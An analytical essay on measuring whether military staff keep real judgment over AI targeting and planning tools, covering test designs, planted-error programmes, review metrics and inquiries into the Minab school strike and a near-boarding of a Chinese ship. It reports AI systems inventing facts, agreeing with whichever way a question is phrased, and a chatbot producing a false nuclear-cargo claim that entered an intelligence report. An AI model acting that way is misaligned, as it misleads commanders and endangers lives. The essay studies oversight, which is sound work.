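Suppose the teams find eight distinct options, and the system showed three of them. The five missing options may be serious omissions, or bad ideas that the system was right to leave out. Judges have to decide which, without knowing where each option came from. Someone should first rewrite all the options in the same format and at the same length, since fluent prose would reveal which ones came from the machine. The judges then consider whether the unit could carry out each option, whether it is lawful, and whether a reasonable commander might prefer it to the ones the system showed.

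They might find that one of the five missing options needs fuel the unit doesn't have, and that two are worse in every respect than an option the system showed. The other two, jamming the radar and waiting a day, are serious alternatives. If the three options that both the teams and the system found are also sound, the system showed three of the teams' five worthwhile options. Both serious alternatives it missed use less force than the ones it showed. In one case this could be chance, but the same pattern over 20 cases would suggest that the tool steers commanders towards force.

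To find out whether the omission affects decisions, the tester can add the two missing options to the screen for half of a new group of officers. If none of those officers picks either option, leaving them out did little harm in this case. If a third of them pick one, many officers who used the original screen would have preferred an option it left out.

The same judges should also assess any options the system lists that none of the teams found. A tool that adds two good options and misses two others has changed the option set without clearly shrinking it. Someone should check the facts behind each option before the judging, because a plausible option may depend on resources that don't exist. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), volunteers protected a simulated site with advice from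 a language model. One user received advice that additional armed units were available, although the model's instructions listed only one.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many options everyone missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the share of marked fish in a second catch. If the teams found eight options, the system listed five and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 5 ÷ 3, or about 13. The two lists together contain ten, so neither found about three. The formula assumes that the teams and the system searched independently, but both will tend to find the obvious options, and a language model has learned from people's writing, so the true number is probably higher.

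Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a gap of this kind. In a July 2025 exercise, US Army strategists in training used a language model to help draft policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model raised the subject of Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Comparing the students' list with the model's would not have revealed it, so a tester should also ask a specialist from outside the exercise what is missing. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the model's omission to its inability to reason beyond patterns in its data. But the scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the students missed it too, so the omission is weak evidence of a limit peculiar to machines.

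Software can also help a staff notice what it has left out. The Modern War Institute published an account of a brigade that gave AI a minor role in developing courses of action. The brigade's executive officer instead had an AI tool write pointed questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A comparison with a staff working unaided could test whether such questions lead to options that would otherwise be missed.

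### Rerunning the system with one thing changed

Some steering comes from the way a system uses its evidence, and a tester can look for it without any officers. She takes a closed case, loads the same model version and settings, removes or rewords one piece of evidence, and runs the system again. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, she has to repeat each version. These invented results come from 20 runs of each:

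| Change to the file | Runs that recommend a strike | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | The baseline |
| Remove the drone image that shows the lifting arm | 6 of 20 | The advice depends heavily on this image |
| Remove the report of families in the farmhouse | 18 of 20 | The report has no visible influence on the advice |
| Replace "long vehicle" with "elongated vehicle" | 9 of 20 | The advice depends on wording that doesn't change the facts |
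| Remove the weather report | 14 of 20 | The difference could easily be chance |

The farmhouse result matters most for human control. An officer who saw the report in the file would assume that the recommendation reflected it, and might not consider the families again herself. The tester should also compare the stated confidence before and after removing evidence. If it stays at 91 percent with half the evidence gone, it is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

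The system may rightly keep its recommendation after the tester removes one report, because another report may be enough to support a strike. She should therefore try removing both. The gap left by a missing report may itself affect the system, and replacing the report with neutral text of the same length reduces that risk. With an image, she can cover the launcher's lifting arm with a grey patch, and on another copy cover an equally large piece of the field. If the model still applies the label "launcher" after the first change but not after the second, it may be recognising the kind of field where launchers are usually parked.

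The same method works for questions staff ask a language model. The assistant that Price and colleagues tested made up a location for the site's main entrance in one answer, but at other times answered that it didn't have this information. Its false claim about extra armed units was a reply to a user who asked whether more were available. Testers can therefore ask important questions in opposite forms, such as "Do we have another armed unit?" and "Is this our only armed unit?" If the model answers yes to both, it is agreeing with whoever asks.

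The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, recommends letting users run such sensitivity analyses themselves where the setting allows. An officer with enough time could then check whether a recommendation rests on a single informant. The reruns show only what the system's output depends on, however. To find out what her decision depends on, testers would need to give some officers the full file and others the reduced one, then compare their decisions.

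### Tracing a summary in both directions

A summary needs a different check, in which the tester looks for a passage in the original reports to support each claim. If 17 of a summary's 20 claims match the reports, two sound more certain than the reports do, and one has no source, the summary is 85 percent accurate by this count.

This check can't find what the summary left out, so a second person reads the original reports and lists the facts a commander would need. He has to do this before seeing the summary, because someone who has read it will tend to list what it contains. If he lists 12 facts and the summary contains nine of them, a quarter are missing. He should also note where the reports contradict each other and trace each report to its origin, because two reports that seem to confirm each other may repeat the same informant.

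To measure the effect on decisions, the tester can give half the officers in a group the summary and the other half the original reports, with enough time to read them. If 60 percent approve the strike after reading the summary and 35 percent after reading the reports, the summary has changed the outcome. The second group may still be wrong, because officers reading a thick file may overlook things that a good summary would have highlighted.

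### Taking the system away

In a withdrawal test, a staff does its normal work without the system at set intervals, and the tester compares the results with a baseline from before the system arrived. The drop in detection among Polish doctors suggests the test is worth running within months of the system's arrival. The test could measure how many launchers analysts find in raw footage, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. Planners could write options for blind judges to assess. Commanders could judge pairs of strikes with the same expected civilian deaths but targets of very different value.

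Each test needs new cases that are as difficult as the earlier ones. The tester can prepare two sets of cases, give half the analysts set A first and set B later, and reverse the order for the other half. Testing too often can skew the results, because every test is also practice. A unit that works without the system every month may keep its skills, but its results are weak evidence about units that never switch the system off.

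Practice can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose analysts find 80 percent of launchers in a test before their unit gets the system and 78 percent a year later. A similar unit without the system improves from 80 to 86 percent on the same two tests, because its analysts have another year's experience and know how the test works. The first unit's score has barely changed, but it is now eight points behind. A force that introduces software one unit at a time can use the units still waiting for it as comparisons. These units are also the best substitute for a baseline if nobody measured one.

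Turnover can also distort the average. In a cell of 20 analysts who average 80 percent, ten might leave over a year and be replaced by recruits who have only ever worked with the system. If the veterans still score 80 percent and the recruits score 60, the average falls to 70 although no individual has lost any skill. A refresher course for the veterans would be wasted. The recruits' score doesn't prove that the software stunted their training either, because recruits may always have scored 60 in their first year. To find out, the tester needs scores from earlier recruits with the same length of service. Turnover can also hide a loss of skill, because if the ten weakest analysts leave, the average may rise even though everyone who stayed has got worse. Testers can avoid both mistakes by reporting veterans and recruits separately and tracking each veteran's scores.

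Poor performance on the first day without the system may be due more to habit or missing maps and forms than to lost skill, so the tester should repeat the test after two days of practice. The commander also needs to know how long recovery takes, in case an enemy jams the network.

The test workload has to suit people working by hand. A cell of 20 that has taken over the work of a much larger staff will fall behind without software, however skilled its members are. The tester should first give them a manageable number of cases and measure the quality of each decision, then separately measure how many cases they can handle.

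### What the 2025 and 2026 exercises measured

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside serving battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and weapons. Testers then compare results with and without the tools.

In the first trial, in April 2025, the battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, quotes an Air Force colonel's initial findings. Average decision time fell sevenfold, the software generated three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was similar to that of people. Because everyone worked unaided first, practice may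 explain part of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gain. Having half the managers use the software first would have removed this doubt.

The second trial, that summer, was about choosing weapons for targets. It measured speed, quantity and quality, and the software was about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander could compare 300 solutions in a fast-moving battle, so the order in which the tools list them is worth testing.

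The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports another comparison from the same trial. The software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people generated three in 16 minutes. A general who helped lead the series said not all of the software's options were viable, and gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

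The Air Force published a more striking result for the third trial, in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable, compared with 48 percent of those that people produced in about 19 minutes. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave participants about 20 pages to absorb beforehand. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

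One lieutenant in that trial called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" and said they gave her team a starting point. That saves time, but it can also anchor a team to the AI's plan. Wilcox and Metcalf saw this happen in a US Army War College game in July 2025, when a team asked an AI for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan ignored resource limits. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour later, one still replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The Air Force could test for anchoring by measuring how much teams' final plans differ from the software's first draft and from the plans of unaided teams.

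The trials have continued in 2026. After one in May, the programme's director told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions. In another in July, software compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which gives no figures. Air Combat Command's article of the same title reports that analysts also studied the operators' workload.

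The Army's staff college compared 14 students working by hand with two who used AI agents to analyse a mission. According to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), the first team took about five hours and the AI team about two, or roughly 70 hours of human work against four. The experimenters scored the AI team's briefing by its resemblance to the human one. It scored 60 percent, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. This method gives no credit for a good idea that only the AI team had, and it would count anything both teams missed as a match. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* acknowledges the risk of lost skill and argues that human validation and training reduce it, but the experiment didn't measure skill over time.

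Price and colleagues came closer to measuring something that bears on agency. They balanced the order of aided and unaided sessions and tracked participants' eyes. Under a heavy workload, participants investigated 84 percent of threats without the assistant and 67 percent with it, although they resolved about the same share either way. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant instead of the events. The participants were ten civilians with no military experience, all employees of the company that had built the assistant, so the size of the effect may differ for trained staff.

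None of these trials reported a measure of agency. An Air Force captain said the second DASH trial showed gains "without losing operator judgment". But an operator who approved whatever the software ranked first could have done well on speed, quantity and workload, and on accuracy too if the software was good. The Air Force may already have the data for a first check. If people and software worked on the same problems, an analyst could count how many of the three human options appeared among the software's ten, and ask judges who aren't told where the options came from whether the missing ones mattered.

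## Watching for the effects during operations

A unit that passes every test in March may review nominations quite differently by September because the model has changed, the enemy has new camouflage, or reviewers have become used to seeing correct labels. In its toolkit, the AutoPractices Project expects systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field as they collect new data, and asks units to keep evaluating them and report back to the testers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automation for long periods weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. The paper is about AI agents in civilian work, where users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

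### Five signals in the log

A unit that keeps good records can track five signals without interrupting anyone's work. Each signal has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject fewer recommendations | The model has improved, or clear weather gives it better images | Reviewers have stopped looking | A second review of a random sample |
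| Time per case falls | Staff have learned the task | They decide from the label alone | Whether they still slow down for blurred images |
| Reviewers open fewer sources | The first source settles most cases, or a colleague has read out the second | They no longer look for evidence against the label | Whether they open more sources when reports conflict |
| Written reasons copy the system's text | The text is accurate and retyping it wastes time | The reviewer has no reason of her own | Asking her the same day to point to the evidence |
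| Reviews get shorter on busy nights | An enemy offensive puts many obvious targets in the open | Staff skip checks to clear the queue | Comparing equally difficult images from busy and quiet nights |

Average review times hide much of how analysts divide their effort. Suppose two analysts both average 40 seconds per image. One spends 25 seconds on clear images and two minutes on dusty ones, where the model errs more, while the other spends 40 seconds on every image. The first seems to adjust her effort to the risk of error, but a monthly report of average times would show no difference between them.

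A rising override rate isn't always a good sign either. Reviewers may have become more careful, but the model may also have got worse, or one embarrassing false alarm may have made everyone suspicious. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, reasons and review times, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight and that someone also has to read individual cases.

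Trends can also reverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Stevenson that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A check in the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence. With targeting software the opposite could happen, with operators suspicious at first and later accepting its recommendations routinely, so a unit needs to repeat the same measurements at regular intervals.

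### Why a 95 percent approval rate says so little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 50. The reviewers might be rejecting at random, or every rejection might be correct.

| | Random rejections | Perfect rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | about 5 | 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | about 45 | 0 |
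| Wrong recommendations approved | about 95 | 50 |

The approval rate is 95 percent in both cases, so it can't show whether the review works. Even when every rejection is correct, half of the errors get through because the reviewers reject too few recommendations to catch them all.

One way to find out is to have other analysts re-examine some of the cases. They should start with the rejections, because there are only 50 and they are very informative. About five will be justified if the original reviewers rejected cases at random, and all 50 if they rejected only errors. Checking rejections won't reveal how many errors the reviewers missed, so the analysts also need a random sample of the approvals.

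Suppose the team agrees with all 50 rejections and finds ten errors in a sample of 200 approvals. At that rate, the full 950 approvals would contain about 48 missed errors, so the reviewers caught roughly half of all errors. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for missed errors runs from about 26 to 85, and the share caught could be between 37 and 66 percent. Reviewing the 250 cases a second time, at ten minutes each, would take about 42 hours, which a unit might manage once a month.

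The second team must not see the system's label or the first reviewer's decision, or the label may influence them in the same way. They should also get fresh evidence for some cases. If they work only from the original file, they will approve a school as a target when the file lists it as a barracks, just as the first reviewer did.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly object to 3 percent of sound approvals, they will report about six of them as errors in the sample of 200, in addition to the ten real errors. A third person, with more time and more sources, should settle the disagreements before anyone calculates an error rate.

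Some of the cases picked for re-review have to be chosen at random, because a hand-picked sample can't be used to estimate the error rate across all cases. Re-reviewing cases that look doubtful does find more errors per hour of work. An opinion article in War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a "live red team" that keeps challenging targeting recommendations, and such a tool could pick out suspicious approvals. But it may have the same blind spots as the system it challenges, which is another reason to keep part of the sample random.

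### What 12 catches out of 60 can show

When testers plant an error, they know the right answer beforehand, whereas a second review depends on people working it out afterwards. If a unit plants 60 wrong nominations over several weeks and its reviewers catch 12, the detection rate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 32 percent.

The interval is wide, but it rules out both explanations for the 95 percent approval rate. Reviewers who rejected 5 percent of everything at random would catch about three of the 60 planted errors, and reviewers whose rejections were all correct would catch about 30. These reviewers are paying some attention to the evidence, but if they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 20 of their 50 rejections are correct and they miss about 80 of the 100 real errors.

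That conclusion depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. The interval should also be wider if a few reviewers handled most of the planted cases.

### Fictional guns in real luggage

Airports have planted false items in live work for 25 years. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* described how the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, was introducing software that showed security staff fictional images of guns and other threats throughout their shifts and recorded their responses. Officials hoped the images would make staff more diligent.

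The method, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was added. If it was, she examines the image again without the added item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who found more fictional items also found more real ones, and a score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. Earlier research had found a moderate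 correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger study is the best evidence that scores on planted items reflect how well screeners find real ones.

However, screeners found a larger share of the fictional items than of the smuggled ones, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean that someone will catch 90 percent of real weapons. Average scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the pictures, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two. In an earlier study, screeners at another airport judged about a third of such images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn about images that look artificial. Planted nominations would have the same problem if, for example, the testers' files always lacked the spelling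 mistakes found in real ones.

It is less clear whether the fictional items make screeners better at their job, because everyone in the airport study worked with them and there was no comparison group. There is good reason to expect that they do, since people tend to miss things they rarely see, and planted items make weapons appear more often.

A screener who presses the button and learns that the item isn't fictional may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a targeting analyst who questions a nomination and learns that it isn't a test could mistake this for confirmation that the target is genuine. When an analyst asks whether a real nomination is a test, the system should therefore always send them back to the evidence instead of answering with a plain no.

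The airport data also contained no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100 percent. A targeting unit can avoid this problem by also recording how often reviewers reject nominations that a second review finds sound.

Planted items could also help a unit decide how long people should review without a break. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over that period, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

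### Keeping a false target from becoming a real one

Unlike a gun that exists only on a screen, a false nomination can get people hurt, because it has a location and someone may fire at it. The units with the weakest review would also approve many of these nominations. Suppose a force plants 1,000 a year and its reviewers approve 80 percent. If the safeguard that removes approved false nominations fails once in 1,000 times, the chance that at least one of the 800 gets past it within the year is 55 percent. A second, independent safeguard with the same failure rate would cut that chance to less than one in 1,000. Two safeguards that consult the same list of false nominations aren't independent, because a nomination missing from the list would get past both.

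As in exercises, reviewers should know that planted errors exist but not which entries are false. The test director and a safety officer on every shift need the full list, and the safety officer needs the authority to stop the test. The commander should approve the programme in advance. Weaponeers, lawyers and firing units should never receive a false entry, so they don't need to recognise one.

The software should withdraw a false entry as soon as the reviewer approves or rejects it. She can get the result at the end of the shift. A good second safeguard is to make the firing software require a code that only genuine nominations can receive. If this system breaks down, it blocks real strikes instead of releasing false ones. That is usually the better failure, though friendly troops waiting for help could die as a result.

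Another danger is that targeting databases exchange entries, so a false barracks may survive in an allied system after the test ends. It may also enter the next model's training data. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop could arise in which training reinforces poor oversight. Something similar could happen here even without planted errors. If developers treat every approval as a correct answer, the model learns to repeat wrong labels that nobody examined.

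Some tests are too dangerous to run during live operations, whatever the safeguards, and should be kept to exercises. To test whether analysts notice a missing alert, a tester would have to hide the warning about a real launcher. A false missile warning could make an air-defence crew fire, and a crew that expects tests could dismiss a real warning as a test. Testing final strike approvals is also too dangerous, because little can stop a strike once it is approved.

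A parallel queue is a middle option between exercises and live planting. It shows reviewers closed cases with known answers on their normal screens, but it isn't connected to any weapon. Each reviewer spends perhaps half an hour per shift on it. Reviewers will probably take more care with these cases if they can tell the two queues apart. For labelling recorded footage, where nobody has to act within minutes, live planting with immediate withdrawal may be worth the risk. For anything closer to firing, the parallel queue is safer because a mistake in it can't kill anyone, though its results are somewhat less realistic.

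### Setting an alarm

A monitoring system needs a rule for when a change deserves attention. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a reviewer goes a day without rejecting anything. A careful reviewer who handles 50 nominations a day and rejects 5 percent of them on average will have such a day about 8 percent of the time by chance. In a cell of ten reviewers, that makes around 23 false alarms a month, and the supervisor will soon ignore the alarms.

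If the same reviewer handles 350 cases in a week and rejects none, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But with a weekly count, a reviewer who stops looking on Monday may approve hundreds of cases before the alarm. At a headquarters with 7,000 cases a week, the count is sensitive enough to detect a fall in the override rate from 5 to 4 percent, but a spell of clear weather could easily cause a drop that small.

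A unit could therefore use two thresholds. Crossing the lower one would prompt a supervisor to read ten recent files, which takes an hour and doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong. Only a much larger change, or problems in those files, would lead to a pause or a formal inquiry. The commander should choose both thresholds before the data arrive.

Scores for individuals need still more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the earlier periods, when the test was still hard enough to separate good screeners from average ones, it took about 100 fictional items per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a score has consequences for someone, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 items on average over the whole study. An analyst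 who sees 100 cases a day, 3 percent of them planted, would need more than two months to see that many. Analysts may differ from one another more or less than airport screeners do, so a force should calculate its own figure.

### When staff work to the measure

When supervisors reward or punish people for a number, people find ways to produce it. A commander who worries about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to reject at least 5 percent of recommendations. The override rate would then look healthy, but a reviewer who is two rejections short at the end of a shift will pick two files that are easy to refuse. If the system improves until only ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the quota forces reviewers to reject at least 40 sound ones.

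The other signals are just as easy to fake. Reviewers can leave a file open without reading it, or reword the system's explanation so that it no longer counts as copied. Planted errors are harder to game, but staff may warn each other when one is reused. The airport in the study replaced at least 10 percent of its fictional images every year, and scores still rose until they no longer separated good screeners from average ones very well. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images first.

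How an organisation responds to low scores also matters. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. Training is the safer response in a targeting cell, because an analyst who fears punishment for missing planted errors can protect herself by refusing anything doubtful. At the same time, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career when the organisation measures throughput.

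A unit can also discourage reviewers from gaming these measures by using several of them and changing which cases it inspects. A reviewer can fake a long review or a high rejection rate, but the easiest way to do well on both planted errors and random second reviews is to examine the evidence.

### Screening conversations for deference

Chat-based systems leave a different record. An officer who asks a language model for options may exchange 40 messages with it before the log shows anything like an approval. No supervisor can read every conversation, but another model can search them for signs that the user has stopped judging for herself, such as repeatedly asking what to do or accepting drafts without questioning or changing them.

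The largest published attempt at this is a study of civilian use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to hand personal decisions to the AI. A small model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one rated each type of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was false beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe risk was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent, and stayed below 1 percent in those about software development.

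To check the larger model, the researchers compared 350 of its ratings, from 50 conversations, with those of one human labeller. The two agreed exactly in 74.29 percent of cases and came within one level of each other in 96.29 percent. The second measure is lenient, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every true rating except "severe". In a separate test, the small model discarded 12.07 percent of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one risk or warning sign. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

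False alarms would be a serious problem for a military version, because the behaviour it looks for may be rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 staff conversations show an officer surrendering her judgment, and a screening model catches nine while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 109 conversations, of which only about one in 12 would be a real case. The flags would still be useful if a trained reader studied all 109 conversations, but a commander who treated each flag as proof would make about 100 false accusations.

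Sharma and colleagues point out that deference isn't necessarily a fault. An officer who accepts a strike option without comment may have checked it on another screen or with the colleague beside her. She may also ask "Are you sure?" and then accept an even more confident version of the same claim. The researchers instructed their rating model not to count such an exchange as effective resistance. A military version of the screening would need the same rule, because officers who learn that software screens their conversations might add such questions out of habit.

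Asking users whether they like the assistant wouldn't solve the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. A better supplement is to have people read a random sample of the conversations that the model did not flag, which is the only way to learn how many cases it misses. They should see the resulting order or briefing beside each conversation, because a chat log alone doesn't show what the officer changed before signing.

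## Investigating a decision that went wrong

Planted errors and monthly samples measure how a unit usually behaves. After a strike on the wrong building, an investigator has to explain one decision, and she already knows how it ended, which makes every missed clue look obvious. She can limit this effect by asking six questions in a fixed order:

1. What did the system show?
2. What did it leave out?
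3. What could the person have checked?
4. Was there time to check it?
5. Did anyone read the evidence differently, and what happened to that reading?
6. Would the decision have differed without the system?

### Answering the six questions

Before starting, the investigator should secure the logs and a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the decision. The people involved should give separate accounts before they see the reconstructed screen, because afterwards they will tend to remember seeing whatever it contains.

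The analyst, the lawyer and the commander may each have seen different information on their screens, so the investigator needs to reconstruct all three displays. She then compares them with all the information the force held at the time. If a missing fact was in the system but not displayed, a designer can correct the display. If it was in another of the force's databases, someone has to connect that database to the system. If the force didn't have it at all, only new intelligence would have helped.

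A check counts as available only if the person had the tools, the permission and some reason to make it. To judge whether there was time, the investigator can time someone else doing the same check and compare the result with the review time in the log. Dissent may turn up in a chat message, a rejected draft or another unit's files. Finding none is weak evidence that everyone agreed, because people who doubt a target don't always record their doubts.

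Investigators can't tell from logs whether the staff would have approved the strike without the system, but they can get a rough answer from an experiment. They remove the outcome from the file, mix the file with 19 ordinary ones and give the set to 40 teams from other units, half of them working without the system. Suppose 17 of the 20 teams with the system approve the strike, compared with nine of the 20 without it. The approval rates are 85 and 45 percent, so at least 47 percent of the approvals with the system (40 of every 85) depended on it. If the original staff resembled these teams, the chance that their approval also depended on the system is at least about even. With so few teams, though, the true gap between the rates could be anywhere from about 13 to 67 percentage points.

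### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab. Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* gives 156 dead, more than 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168, and Iranian authorities later said at least 175. The highest total, "nearly 200", appears in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

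The Pentagon has published no findings from its inquiry into the Iran school strike, so nearly everything known about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials. A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted it in April, according to the Los Angeles Times. In July, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had still not begun the last phase. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cited sources who said officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections. The cause was still not public on 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), in which the Russian news site 72news.ru relayed The Atlantic.

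The staff who planned the strike had a file that classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that this entry went into Maven with other potential targets and "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). "Emerged" could mean that software ranked the site or that people picked it. Former officials told Albergotti that a fixed site like this would have come from a list people had compiled over decades (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One's account gave Claude no direct part in recommending targets. People classified the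 site and approved the strike, but it isn't publicly known how the site got from the long list to the first day's list.

The file omitted changes at the site that a US intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019. The analyst had recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry.

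The targeting staff's imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base two years earlier, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. If these dates are right, the staff's imagery may have been good enough to reveal a school, and the more serious fault was that nobody had changed the classification since before the walls went up.

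Reviewers could have ordered a newer image. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes one from 1 December 2025 showing people in front of the school. An internet search would have helped too, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. US doctrine offers commanders an optional vetting step, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step on the opening day of a campaign, but it's unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out for Minab. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, didn't review the site. Officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised concerns.

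Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be accurate. If staff skipped a check because Maven had raised no warning, they made an omission error, even if Maven wasn't built to give such warnings.

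Haste can explain why nobody caught the error just before the February strike. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes in Maven, and the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day added to the pressure. But earlier reviews had also missed the error, and haste doesn't account for that, because the site hadn't moved and the US had had years to correct the entry.

It is unknown whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A slower staff might have produced a shorter list that left out the school. But the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for CENTCOM, and the wrong entry would have been in the database whatever software the staff used.

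A UN fact-finding mission found in September that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, an outdated building record was only part of the case for the strike. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime and that the US had acted recklessly. The US State Department rejected the findings. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which is easy to misread as a finding that the US knew it was a school. The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and recklessness means ignoring a known risk that it was civilian.

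### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the report originated, answered CNN's request for comment, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

An analyst at the command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Commanders treated it like any other report. Military aircraft were in the air, and an armed team was preparing to board.

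Shortly before the operation, officials read the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The reason they looked again isn't public. They may have doubted the claim first, or they may have first learned that a chatbot was involved. If the claim itself raised doubts, a more plausible error might have gone unnoticed. If they checked because they learned about the chatbot, labeling the report as AI-assisted could have led them to catch the error much earlier.

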